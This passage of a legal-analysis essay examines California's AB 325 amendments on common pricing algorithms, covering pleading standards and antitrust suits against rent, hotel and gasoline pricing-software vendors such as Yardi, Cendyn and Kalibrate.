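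Yardi could correctly reply that each landlord chooses its own comparable buildings and settings, but the landlords would still be using the same code to turn rivals' rents into recommendations. A landlord that had switched off every feature based on outside data would have a better argument that it was not using a common pricing algorithm.

Clause (a) would still require an agreement that illegally restrains trade, and Markman found none. The new pleading rule would not help the renters, since their complaint had already survived its first challenge under the old law. *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (Cary, Nyong'o and Byrne, 2026) describes the rule as applying to motions to dismiss. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, but they still have to produce evidence that tends to exclude it at summary judgment.

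The renters' best argument would be that Markman gave too much weight to private data. The legislature considered a ban limited to nonpublic data and then removed that limit, so California law now covers price fixing through a program based on public rents. A judge could no longer treat the lack of pooled data as decisive and would have to ask whether the landlords had adopted the program together.

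This argument is right about the definition but doesn't supply the missing evidence that landlords were cooperating. Markman never held that price fixing requires private data. The renters had offered the data exchange as their proof of cooperation, and they had no other proof when the exchange turned out not to exist. AB 325 does not treat common use as a substitute for that proof, although the April 2025 draft nearly did.

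The argument might make more difference to how a new case proceeds. The Mach renters agreed to limit the first phase of discovery to data, which suited the theory in their complaint but not the one they adopted later. Renters who relied on joint adoption from the start could oppose that limit and ask for landlords' emails about why they signed up and what they knew about their rivals. The Duffy renters have now won permission to seek evidence from landlords. But the defendants would almost certainly win again under clause (a) on the evidence Markman had.

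Renters could also allege vertical price fixing, which does not require an agreement among landlords. Markman wrote that California still treats it as illegal per se. If a licence obliged a landlord to charge Yardi's recommended rent, renters could argue that the licence itself fixed the price, and clause (a) expressly covers contracts. But Markman found that the licences only permitted landlords to use the software and contained no price-fixing terms, so even a landlord that always followed the recommendations would not have promised to do so.

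Clause (b) could change the case more, because coercion requires no agreement between landlords. *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the renters in Duffy have asked for more information about how Yardi's employees allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents. The source code would not rebut a claim like that, since it can't show what an employee told a landlord over the phone. But the renters would need to prove more than persistent sales advice. The Senate Judiciary Committee described coercion as imposing "negative consequences" on someone who does not accept the price (quoted in Cary and colleagues).

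## Hotel pricing software and the lower pleading standard

The Mach renters got to see Yardi's source code and lost because it contradicted their claims. Hotel guests who sued over pricing software have mostly lost earlier, on motions to dismiss, before they could demand many documents. Federal judges dismissed three of their suits in 2024 and 2025. One appeals court upheld one of those dismissals, and in July 2026 a different appeals court reversed another.

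Section 16756.1, the other half of AB 325, lowers the pleading standard for Cartwright Act complaints. Plaintiffs must still plausibly allege an agreement, but they no longer have to allege facts tending to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently, which some courts had required.

### What a complaint needs under Twombly

The federal standard comes from *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet customers had sued the regional phone companies that once held local monopolies. None of the companies had seriously tried to win customers in another's territory, and all had resisted small newcomers in their own. The customers inferred that the companies had agreed to do this. The US Supreme Court ruled that the complaint was not enough, because it thought each company had good reasons of its own to do both.

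A complaint has to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, which is more than possible but less than probable. If it relies on parallel conduct (competitors doing similar things), it must also allege context that suggests they agreed beforehand. The Court was worried that the cost of discovery can push companies to settle weak cases.

Lower courts usually look for that context in plus factors. Suppose three petrol stations raise their prices by five cents on the same Monday, which is parallel conduct. The complaint has one plus factor if the stations were losing customers to the next town, because the increase would then hurt a station acting alone. It has another if the owners had met for breakfast on Sunday, because that gave them an opportunity to make a deal. A strong motive to conspire can be a third.

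The phrase "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action" comes from rulings about stages of a case after the complaint. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed a jury's finding that a herbicide maker had conspired with some of its distributors to fix resale prices and cut off a discounter. The Court held that such a finding requires evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. Two years later, in *Matsushita v. Zenith*, it applied the same test at summary judgment. The test is reasonable at that stage because the plaintiff has normally read the defendants' emails and questioned their employees.

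*Twombly* mentioned this test without applying it to complaints, but some federal courts came close to doing so. In a 2013 securities case, *In re Century Aluminum*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, required something more from complaints whose facts fit an innocent explanation just as well as a guilty one. Facts tending to exclude the innocent explanation were one example. A year earlier, the federal appeals court in New York had held in an antitrust case, *Anderson News*, that a complaint need not rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis therefore overstates the federal rule a little when it writes that antitrust plaintiffs generally have to plead facts that exclude independent action, since only some federal judges have required this.

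### Las Vegas and the abandoned conspiracy claim

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip of using Cendyn's pricing software to inflate room rates. Each hotel allegedly gave Cendyn its private price and occupancy data and received recommended rates. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to calculate another's recommendations, or that any hotel had to accept them. The trial judge, Miranda Du, noted that the hotels had started using the software at different times over about ten years, which made a secret understanding among them harder to believe. She dismissed the case in May 2024.

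The guests had originally alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. On appeal they dropped that claim and argued only that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in August 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic "Collusion" Theories* explains that the court saw the licences as "ordinary sales contracts", which left each hotel as free to set its rates as before. Since no single licence restrained trade, a large number of them did not either.

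The court wrote that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information among its customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). It also noted in a footnote that hotels could have agreed with one another to follow Cendyn's recommendations. Such an agreement could also have made a difference, but the guests had given up their claim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

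The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. That left the decision in place, but it does not mean that the justices agree with the result.

### Atlantic City and the revived complaint

*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* concerns the same vendor and software family, Rainmaker. Guests sued Cendyn and several Atlantic City casino-hotels, alleging that each hotel continuously fed Rainmaker its current, private room rates and occupancy, that the software processed this together with rivals' data, and that the hotels accepted its recommendations about 90% of the time. Rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell.

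A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the complaint in September 2024 because it described a wheel without a rim. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, reversed her decision. It disagreed with each of her main reasons:

| Trial court's objection | Third Circuit's answer |
|---|---|
| The hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years | They were all using it, and leaving their pricing to it, during the period covered by the complaint |
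| The complaint did not allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data or passed it from one hotel to another | Each hotel allegedly gave private data and received recommendations based on its rivals' private data, which had much the same effect |
| Each hotel kept the final decision on its rates | Competitors who agree on prices have fixed them even if they sometimes depart from the agreement |

The answer about timing is more convincing for some hotels than for others. A hotel that signed up in the fourteenth year could have known exactly which rivals it was joining. The first hotel, like Yardi's earliest customers, could not have known this, but it could have joined an understanding later by continuing to follow the software's recommendations once its rivals were using it.

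The complaint did not describe confidential information passing between hotels, which the trial judge had called a "fatal defect." Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the appeals court refused to make guests explain, before discovery, exactly how the program worked. The program is proprietary, so only Cendyn could have told them.

The hotels' freedom to reject a rate also carried less weight than it had in Las Vegas. Hotels could allegedly override the software only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and they received scores based on how often they did so. RealPage's landlords also faced pressure to accept its recommendations, but they departed from them far more often. An acceptance rate of 90% is much better evidence that hotels had given up control of their prices. It is not conclusive, since a hotel might accept nearly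 every recommendation because the recommendations were good.

Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* lists the plus factors the court accepted. Years of financial trouble gave the hotels a motive to conspire, and the market had few competitors and was hard to enter. The hotels knew that their rivals used Cendyn. They also had chances to talk at industry events and had suddenly changed long-standing business practices.

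The most interesting plus factor was that high rates seemed to be bad business for a casino. Suppose a casino-hotel can fill 800 of its 1,000 rooms at $150 a night or 950 at $120, while its rivals keep their rates where they are. The lower rate brings in $6,000 less from rooms. But if each occupied room also brings in $100 from gambling, the extra 150 rooms add $15,000, so the hotel gains $9,000 a night (ignoring the cost of cleaning the rooms). If a casino refuses to cut its rate, it looks as though it expects its rivals to refuse as well. The inference is weaker for landlords, who earn only rent from their tenants.

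The Third Circuit assumed the allegations were true and made no finding about how Rainmaker works. It said there was nothing inherently wrong with using pricing algorithms, and it distinguished the alleged use of Rainmaker from competitors happening to use the same spreadsheet or formula. Susman Godfrey, the guests' law firm, notes that the unanimous ruling sends the case back to New Jersey, where the guests must still prove their allegations.

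### Whether the two appeals conflict

Lawyers disagree about how much the two decisions conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) says the appeals courts split in nearly identical cases. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict. Arnold & Porter thinks the decisions can largely be reconciled, because the guests in the two cases argued different theories and alleged different facts.

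Arnold & Porter seems right about the law. The Ninth Circuit never ruled on a hub-and-spoke claim, and it said that shared confidential data might have changed its decision. But the two complaints described related products from one vendor, and only one complaint alleged that the vendor used rivals' confidential data. If the products worked the same way in both cities, one group of guests had the facts wrong or left out an important one, and a court can't settle that on a motion to dismiss.

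The New Jersey judge and the three judges who reversed her disagreed more sharply. They applied the same standard, *Twombly*, to the same complaint and reached opposite conclusions. A judge's reading of "plausible" can therefore matter as much as the formal rule, so the effect of section 16756.1 is harder to predict.

Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim of agreement among users can survive if competitors allegedly gave private data to a vendor that pooled it for recommendations, but fails without pooled data. The decisions on RealPage, Yardi and the Atlantic City hotels fit the first half of this pattern. A case about MultiPlan, a platform that health insurers use when deciding what to pay doctors outside their networks, survived in July 2025 on somewhat different facts. According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint alleged that MultiPlan carried messages between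 insurers about how their competitors set rates, and that using the platform would have been against each insurer's interests unless the others used it too.

### Why Dai failed

Of the three cases, *Dai v. SAS* has the closest connection to California, because a judge in the Northern District of California heard it. Hotel customers sued five hotel chains, the maker of a hotel revenue management system called IDeaS, and SAS, whose analytics software the system relied on. The customers alleged that the chains had used the system to charge more than a competitive market would allow.

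Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the claim against SAS on 21 March 2025 because the customers had not alleged a plausible hub-and-spoke conspiracy, according to A&O Shearman's *California District Court Grants Software Company's Motion To Dismiss* (2025). In July he dismissed the case over the chains' use of the system. Morrison Foerster grouped the decision with the two Cendyn dismissals before the Third Circuit reversed one of them. In all three cases, the courts saw too little connection between a hotel's choice to license software and higher prices, particularly without an allegation that the software used competitors' confidential information in its recommendations.

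A hotel chain might well buy pricing software even if no rival did, just to forecast how many rooms it will sell on a Friday in June. Without pooled data or some sign that the chains were relying on one another, the customers' allegations showed only that five companies had bought a useful product.

### What section 16756.1 keeps and removes

Under Section 16756.1, a complaint is sufficient if it contains facts demonstrating that an agreement to restrain trade is "plausible". The plaintiff does not have to allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". The section begins "Notwithstanding any other law", so it overrides any California rule that sets a higher pleading standard.

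The lower pleading standard applies to a complaint for "any violation of this chapter", which means every Cartwright Act claim, whether or not it involves an algorithm. It covers, for example, claims that builders rigged bids by telephone or that hospitals agreed on nurses' pay by email. It could become the most widely used part of AB 325.

The guitar buyers, for example, lost because Judge Bea thought the facts fit separate decisions just as well as an agreement. If they brought the same claim under the Cartwright Act in a California court today, they could argue that they no longer have to allege facts that favor an agreement over separate decisions. The manufacturers would reply that facts equally consistent with innocence do not make a conspiracy plausible. Judge Pregerson thought the buyers had alleged enough even under the federal standard, so a court could easily accept their argument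 under a lower one.

Section 16756.1 is best read as setting the standard for alleging an agreement, without changing what else a plaintiff must allege. Taken literally, it would let a plaintiff allege only a plausible agreement, without alleging a loss. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, because a private plaintiff's right to sue depends on an injury to its business or property.

On that reading, the lower pleading standard would not have changed the result of the appeal in *Gibson*. Everyone accepted that the hotels had contracts with Cendyn, and the guests lost because those contracts did not restrain trade. The standard also does little for a plaintiff who relies only on clause (b), because coercion requires no agreement.

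### The Dai allegations under both standards

The Dai customers sued under the Sherman Act, so section 16756.1 would not have applied to their claim even if it had been in force. The table starts with a hypothetical complaint that makes the same allegations under the Cartwright Act in a California court this year. It compares that complaint, and two stronger versions of it, under section 16756.1 and under the strict federal approach of *Century Aluminum*.

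| What the customers allege | Strict federal approach | Section 16756.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chains used the same system and rates were too high | Dismissed | Probably dismissed |
| The same, and each chain knew that the others used it and raised rates while more of its rooms stood empty | Could be dismissed if costs explain the rates equally well | Probably survives |
| The same, and the system used each chain's private bookings to recommend rates to the others | Probably survives | Survives |

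The original complaint probably fails under either pleading standard. Under section 16756.1, the customers would not have to show that the chains had no independent reason to buy the system. They would still need facts that suggest an agreement, and the chains' high rates and use of the same software are weak evidence of one.

The result is most likely to differ for the second version. Raising rates while rooms are empty could mean that each chain trusted the others not to undercut it, or that housekeepers' wages had gone up and a cheap booking no longer covered the cost of cleaning the room. If a judge found both explanations equally plausible, a strict federal approach would require the customers to allege something that counted against the wage explanation, such as rates rising far more than wages, but section 16756.1 removes that requirement.

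Even here, whether AB 325 changes the outcome depends on the federal judge. In *Starr v. Baca* (2011), a civil rights case, the Ninth Circuit held that a complaint survives if the plaintiff's explanation and the defendant's are both plausible. A judge who followed *Starr* would probably let the second version proceed even without AB 325.

### A lower standard or the old California one

The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw AB 325's new pleading section as a clarification. When California courts test a complaint, they assume that the properly alleged facts and any facts they can reasonably infer from them are true, and a state statute requires them to read complaints liberally. Under section 16756, an older part of the Cartwright Act, a complaint can describe a combination's purpose or effects and the defendant's part in it without saying how, when or where the combination began. The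 committee viewed demanding plus factors in a complaint as a federal practice that did not belong in California, and it expected the new section to prevent that practice from "seeping into California law".

The Mach complaint lends the committee some support because it survived in August 2024, well before AB 325. But it alleged pooling of private data and might have survived in federal court too.

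But California's courts have sometimes been stricter than the committee suggested. In *Freeman v. San Diego Association of Realtors* (1999), a state appeals court wrote that Cartwright Act complaints need a "high degree of particularity". A defendant could use decisions like that, as well as federal ones, to attack a thin complaint, and the plaintiff could answer both directly by citing section 16756.1.

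Morgan Lewis thinks the section does lower the pleading standard, and expects more collusion suits in California, with more of them reaching discovery. It suggests that the legislature was reacting to dismissals like those in *Gibson* and *Cornish-Adebiyi*. The Third Circuit has since revived *Cornish-Adebiyi* under *Twombly* itself, so federal law already provided at least part of what the legislature wanted.

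The firm also asks whether courts might still require more than parallel conduct to find a conspiracy plausible. They probably will. "Plausible" is the federal word, and a defendant can argue that the legislature adopted its federal meaning, which parallel conduct alone has never satisfied. The committee's analysis partly supports this argument, because it says the bill would not open the floodgates to suits against defendants who "demonstrate no signs of engaging in a conspiracy". A plaintiff has to allege some sign, which may closely resemble a plus factor even if the judge does not call it one.

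So the section probably makes little difference to a plaintiff with strong facts or almost none. It helps most when the judge would otherwise have dismissed the complaint because of a tie.

### A tie at summary judgment

A plaintiff who gets past the pleading stage still faces summary judgment, which section 16756.1 does not change because it mentions only the complaint. The leading California case is *Aguilar v. Atlantic Richfield* (2001), in which a driver sued nine oil companies on behalf of consumers. She alleged they had conspired to restrict the supply of the cleaner petrol that California required and to raise its price.

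The companies offered sworn statements that they had made their decisions independently. The driver pointed to evidence such as their use of an outside service that circulated prices, an earlier technology similar to the tools AB 325 covers. The Supreme Court of California ruled for the companies. It held that evidence as consistent with independent competition as with a conspiracy is not enough for a trial. A plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action.

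If section 16756.1 means what it appears to mean, hotel guests can get past a motion to dismiss even if the facts they allege fit conspiracy and independent action equally well. They still lose at summary judgment if discovery turns up no stronger evidence.

In the time in between, the plaintiffs may find an email that tips the evidence in their favor. The hotels may also prefer to settle rather than pay for years of discovery, which is what worried the Supreme Court in *Twombly*. The section could lead to more settlements without changing who would win at trial.

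### Why the section may not apply in federal court

The other limit depends on whether the case is in state or federal court. Federal courts often hear claims under state law. They apply the state's law to the substance of the claim but follow their own rules of procedure. Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covers what a complaint must contain, and *Twombly* is an interpretation of that rule.

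The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Berk v. Choy* (2026). A Delaware law required patients suing for medical malpractice to provide an expert's affidavit that their claim had merit. The Court held that the requirement did not apply in federal court because Rule 8 already sets what a plaintiff must provide about the merits at the start of a case.

The reasoning that kept Delaware from adding to Rule 8 in federal court should presumably also keep California from requiring less than some federal judges do. A plaintiff could argue that section 16756.1 is substantive because it reflects California's view of how readily courts should infer an agreement. That argument is difficult to make because the section describes what "a complaint" must contain. A federal judge will therefore probably apply *Twombly* to a Cartwright Act claim.

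This could keep the section from applying to many class actions. Only federal courts can hear Sherman Act claims, so a plaintiff who wants the California standard has to leave them out. Even then, defendants can usually move a class action to federal court if it has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake, and any class member is from a different state than any defendant.

Hotel guests are especially likely to fall under that rule, because people who stay at a hotel in San Diego come from all over the country and the large chains are mostly based elsewhere. Renters have a better chance of staying in state court. A federal court must generally send a case back if the main defendants and at least two thirds of the class are Californian, which might be true if tenants in Sacramento sued local landlords and a California vendor such as Yardi.

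The state Attorney General can also keep a case in state court more easily, because a suit he brings for California's residents is not a class action under the federal rule. But California joined the Justice Department's case against RealPage in federal court, and private plaintiffs also chose federal court for an early AB 325 suit about gasoline prices.

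## Kalibrate, gasoline prices and an early lawsuit under AB 325

Three drivers filed the gasoline suit, *Casciani v. Knowledge Support Systems*, in federal court in Sacramento on 22 June 2026. Knowledge Support Systems, which does business as Kalibrate, sells software that sets prices at gas stations. The other defendants are retailers that allegedly use it, including Marathon (which controls many of the state's ARCO stations), BP, 7-Eleven, Circle K, Walmart and Albertsons. Together, these retailers operate more than 1,700 stations, about 10% of California's total, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices* (2026).

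In *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, the drivers' lawyer, Economides, calls Kalibrate the "central nervous system" of a conspiracy to end price competition between stations. Kalibrate denies the claims. Its legal director told the Los Angeles Times that it provides "lawful, innovative fuel-pricing technology", McGlinchy (2026) reported in *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says*. Walmart said it would answer in court, and BP declined to comment. There is no public report of a ruling or of a detailed reply from any defendant, so the description of the software below is the drivers' allegation.

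### How the software allegedly sets a price

Anyone can read a station's price from the road, but only the station knows how many gallons it sells at that price. Each retailer allegedly gives Kalibrate its past and forecast costs and sales volumes, and its planned margins, which are what remains of the price after paying for the fuel. Kalibrate's central system combines these with other data in an elasticity model, which estimates how strongly sales respond to price. The model can predict how many gallons a station would lose by charging three cents more, and how nearby rivals would react.

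In one brochure, Kalibrate gives an example in which its advice reduces a station's sales by 2.2% but raises its profit by $587 a week. If the station had been selling 25,000 gallons a week at a margin of 30 cents a gallon, its sales would fall to 24,450 gallons and its profit would rise from $7,500 to $8,087. Its margin would then be about 33 cents, so drivers would pay about three cents more per gallon. Economides calls higher profits on fewer gallons a "hallmark of anticompetitive behavior". That is too strong, because a station that had been charging too little could get the same result by raising its price independently.

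The software then changes the price on the pumps and the roadside sign. A Kalibrate diagram shows the software making 80% of changes automatically and flagging 20% of sites for a person to review. Kalibrate also advertises that customers leave up to 90% of pricing decisions to the software. Landlords using RealPage followed its recommendations much less closely. But Kalibrate's percentages come from its marketing and describe customers in general, so they may not be accurate for stations in California.

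In a "restoration", nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices sharply at about the same time. Kalibrate's software allegedly lets a customer choose "Initiate change" or "Follow restoration" under the heading "Market-wide price changes".

A court would need to know what happens when someone selects these options. If "Initiate change" alerts other Kalibrate customers or raises their prices, it resembles the messages the airlines allegedly sent through their shared fare system. But it might only raise one retailer's own prices across a town, while "Follow restoration" matches increases already on rivals' signs. In that case, the software automates what Ohlhausen's desert station owners did legally. Economides quotes the menu but does not describe any signal passing from one retailer to another.

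### Whether rivals' private data affects the price

When asked, Kalibrate has said that each customer's pricing is "exclusively based on data entered by that individual customer". Economides argues that Kalibrate's marketing contradicts this. The company promises customers "complete visibility" on their competitors and advertises that it collects data from more than 6,000 sources. It also allegedly showed potential customers the private sales volumes of competing stations during product demonstrations.

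The demonstrations are the best evidence of the three, if they happened as alleged. But Kalibrate might have estimated those volumes without help from the competing stations. By Economides' own account, Kalibrate's sources include surveys, reports from other companies and the locations of drivers' phones. Kalibrate's statement about customers' own data could also be true even if the software considers rivals' prices, because a retailer can type in the prices on nearby signs, much as users of RealPage's LRO typed in rivals' rents.

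Kalibrate's source code could settle the question, as Yardi's did in *Mach*, though it could favour either side.

### What economists found in Germany

The main research behind the suit is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The economists had detailed price records for individual stations, but no list of which had adopted the software or when.

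They therefore looked for structural breaks, meaning dates when a station's pricing suddenly changed. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, lists the signs they used: how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For example, a station had probably adopted software if it had changed its price four times a day for a year, then suddenly began changing it ten times a day and responding to rivals within minutes. Most of the breaks came around the time the software spread, which supports the method.

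Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because a station might buy software when it already expects its margins to rise. The economists therefore used decisions made at each brand's headquarters. When a brand adopts software across its network, its station in a particular town becomes more likely to use it, for reasons that have little to do with competition in that town.

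In a 2020 draft, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with just two stations, margins did not change if one adopted it, and rose by 28% if both did. The drivers cite higher figures from the study, 15% on average and 38% when two direct competitors adopted the software.

If the software only helped stations forecast demand, a station should benefit even when its rival had not adopted it. Margins rose only when both stations adopted it, which suggests that the software weakened competition between them. This is good evidence that pricing software can make drivers pay more.

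The evidence from the German stations is much weaker on whether there was an agreement. *Algorithmic collusion* points out that nobody knows how many of them were using the same software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, their article on their own study, Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss the risk that a shared vendor becomes a hub through which its customers coordinate. Alternatively, two competing stations may have used separate programs that reacted to each other so quickly that undercutting stopped being worthwhile. AB 325 would not cover that case, because the stations would not be using a common pricing algorithm.

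Economides also writes that the stations in the study used tools "including Kalibrate Fuel Pricing". The economists inferred adoption from price patterns and could not tell from them which vendor's software a station used, so their estimates cannot show what Kalibrate's software did.

### Checking the alleged overcharge

Economides uses the German study to estimate that drivers at the defendants' stations overpay by about 6 cents a gallon on average, and by as much as 30 cents where many stations use the software. He equates the 30 cents with a 4.5% price increase, which implies a price of about $6.67 a gallon. According to McGlinchy, the average price in California was $5.43 about a week after the filing. A 4.5% increase on that price would be about 24 cents.

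Economides puts ARCO's margin in 2021 at roughly 37 cents a gallon. On that margin, the German increase of 15% would be between 5 and 6 cents, close to his average, and the increase of 38% would be about 14 cents, less than half of his higher figure of 30 cents. The 38% also comes from pairs of direct competitors that had both adopted software, whereas the defendants control less than half the stations in every Californian area that Economides lists.

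His evidence from California is thin:

| Retailer | Allegation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Marathon | ARCO's margin rose from about 37 cents in 2021 to as much as 67 cents in 2022 | Marathon had licensed the software since at least 2020, and it adopted a new strategy of higher prices and lower volume around 2021 |
| Albertsons | Prices quickly rose by 3 to 4 cents at one site that adopted the software | One station's prices do not show what its rivals were charging at the time |
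| TravelCenters | It told investors that margins rose by more than $1 a gallon at certain sites | These may have been its most successful sites |

The software also cannot explain why California's prices first rose so far above what costs and taxes would justify. That premium of 40 to 50 cents a gallon dates from about 2015, but by Economides' own account most of the defendants began using Kalibrate in 2020 or later. S&P Global's *California gasoline lawsuit shifts focus to retailers after refinery crackdown* (2026) reports that the California Energy Commission no longer attributes the premium entirely to excess profit. Refinery closures have cut the state's refining capacity by 30% in five years, and the commission now considers tighter supply part of the explanation.

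Economides' best-known figure is that every extra cent per gallon costs California's drivers $134 million a year. That is correct for all drivers in the state, who buy 13.4 billion gallons a year, but the proposed class includes only people who bought gasoline at the defendants' stations while those stations were using Kalibrate. If 10% of the state's stations sell 10% of its gasoline, an extra cent costs customers at those stations $13.4 million a year.

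### Whether a third of the stations could keep prices up

Gasoline markets are local, because driving across the county uses up the few cents saved. Economides therefore lists the defendants' share of stations by area. The share ranges from about 26% in Redwood City to 41% in Lodi, and the defendants control 17 of 52 stations in Victorville. These shares are near the bottom of the range in the federal complaint against RealPage, and most stations in each area could still undercut the defendants.

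A minority can still profit from raising prices together. Suppose a town has ten similar stations, each selling 4,000 gallons a day at a margin of 30 cents. A station that raises its price by 6 cents alone loses 20% of its sales, divided evenly among the other nine. If several stations raise their prices together, each picks up some of the customers who leave the others. The table assumes that the remaining stations do not change their prices:

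| Stations that charge 6 cents more | Gallons each of them sells a day | Daily profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | $1,200 |
| One | 3,200 | $1,152 |
| Two | 3,289 | $1,184 |
| Three | 3,378 | $1,216 |
| Four | 3,467 | $1,248 |

In this town, three stations out of ten are just enough to make the increase profitable. If drivers were more sensitive to price, and a station that raised its price alone lost 30% of its sales instead of 20%, even four stations would lose money by raising their prices.

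Each of the three stations would also be tempted to leave, because it would earn $1,253 a day instead of $1,216 if it went back to the old price while the other two kept the higher one. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, participants who could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm repeatedly overrode it or undercut its prices. As a result, market prices fell in later rounds and fewer participants used the algorithm. A retailer that lets software change 80% or 90% of its prices is less likely to override the software or undercut its prices, so the rate of automation matters to the drivers' case.

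The effect also depends on how the other seven stations react. When three rivals charge more, the seven gain customers and may raise their own prices a little, which would make the increase safer for the three. Or one of the seven may advertise that it is the cheapest in town. In the German study, margins did not change when only one station in a pair adopted software, which suggests that partial adoption can have little effect.

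But the listed shares may understate Kalibrate's reach. Kalibrate keeps most of its customers' names confidential, so Economides left room in the complaint to add ten more retailers. The number of stations also matters less than which ones they are. ARCO has long been known for low prices, and if the cheapest station in town charges more, its rivals are under less pressure to keep their prices down.

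The drivers want the court to apply the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, they would need much better evidence about each local market than a count of stations.

### What the drivers could recover

The proposed class covers purchases from 22 June 2022 onwards, but some defendants allegedly started using the software later. A rough estimate of damages up to the filing date therefore begins with a count of station-years, where one station-year is one station using Kalibrate for one year. In the figures below, a start date of "at least 2025", for example, counts as January 2025.

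| Retailers | Stations | Years of use in the class period | Station-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon, EG America, Speedway and Albertsons | 1,291 | 4 | 5,164 |
| TravelCenters | 16 | 3.5 | 56 |
| Circle K and Walmart | 425 | 1.5 | 638 |
| Total | 1,732 | | 5,858 |

If 1,700 stations are 10% of the total, California has about 17,000, and the average station sells about 788,000 gallons a year. The class would have bought about 4.6 billion gallons. At 6 cents a gallon, the overcharge would be $277 million, or $831 million after trebling.

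Each one-cent change in the assumed overcharge changes the total by about $46 million before trebling. The table also counts all of Marathon's 1,000 or so ARCO stations, although Economides alleges only that Marathon has been using the software at "hundreds" of stations. If the number is 500, the total overcharge falls to $182 million. The total could also be higher, because large chains may sell more gasoline per station than the average.

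Economides writes of a "multi-billion dollar drain" on the state's economy. To reach that amount, he would have to count drivers who bought from other stations and are not in the proposed class, on the theory that those stations raised their prices too.

### How the complaint uses AB 325

The drivers claim violations of the Cartwright Act and the Unfair Competition Law, but not of the Sherman Act. ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* notes that earlier suits over pricing algorithms relied mainly on federal law, and calls this suit one of the first to refer to the recent changes to California law. *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, similarly describes it as among the first under AB 325, though neither article names another such suit.

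Kalibrate's software would very likely count as a common pricing algorithm, because many retailers use it and it allegedly considers rivals' prices when it sets a customer's own. That would be true even if Kalibrate proved that it never pools private sales volumes. Economides calls the software an "illegal common pricing algorithm", but being a common pricing algorithm is not enough to make it illegal under clause (a), which the drivers have chosen. That clause also requires an agreement that illegally restrains trade.

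They allege two kinds of agreement, one of which is between each retailer and Kalibrate. Economides argues that a retailer's contract is illegal because the retailer gives up its data and its control over prices in return for protection from competition. This theory has the same weakness as the guests' appeal in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated similar licences as ordinary sales contracts. Stations can override Kalibrate's prices, and Economides quotes no contract term that requires a retailer to charge them. *Gibson* concerned the Sherman Act, but a federal judge in Sacramento would probably take it seriously.

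The other alleged agreement is among the retailers, who supposedly adopted the software with a "shared understanding" that their competitors were doing the same. The drivers have more evidence for this claim. In its marketing, Kalibrate tells retailers to avoid a "race to the bottom", warns that a price cut could start a "downward spiral" for everyone in the market, and says "Your competitors look to you to set the prices". Economides presents these statements as an invitation to collude, much like the advertising in *Duffy v. Yardi*.

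The revived case about Atlantic City's casino-hotels involves similar allegations. A former Cendyn executive allegedly warned hotels about a "race to the bottom," according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026), and the alleged acceptance rate was also about 90%. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind the court in Sacramento, but the drivers' lawyers will surely cite it.

Kalibrate's secrecy about its customers is a problem for the drivers, because it is harder to join a conspiracy with unknown companies. They answer that Kalibrate advertises that it sets prices for eight of the ten largest American fuel retailers. A Californian chain could infer from this that some of its competitors were customers, and the test applied in *Mach* does not require it to know which ones.

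The retailers also adopted the software at very different times. Albertsons had it by 2009, Marathon and EG America by 2020, and Walmart and Circle K by 2025. In the hotel case, the Third Circuit did not see a 14-year spread in adoption dates as a problem, because all the hotels were using the software during the period covered by the complaint. By the drivers' own dates, Walmart and Circle K may have been without Kalibrate for more than half of the period covered by the drivers' complaint.

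The drivers' complaint lists the traditional plus factors, such as the cost of opening a rival station and the risk of handing private data to a company that also prices for competitors. It does not rely on AB 325's easier pleading standard, which probably does not apply in federal court. Filing in state court might not have helped for long, because none of the named defendants is a citizen of California and they could probably have moved the case to federal court. The complaint also has no claim under clause (b), although it alleges that some brands control which software their franchised stations use.

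### Purchases made before AB 325 took effect

About 88% of the time between the start of the class period and the filing of the suit fell before 1 January 2026. California courts generally presume that a new statute applies only to later conduct, unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise. But if a statute merely clarifies what the law already meant, applying it to past conduct does not change anyone's obligations.

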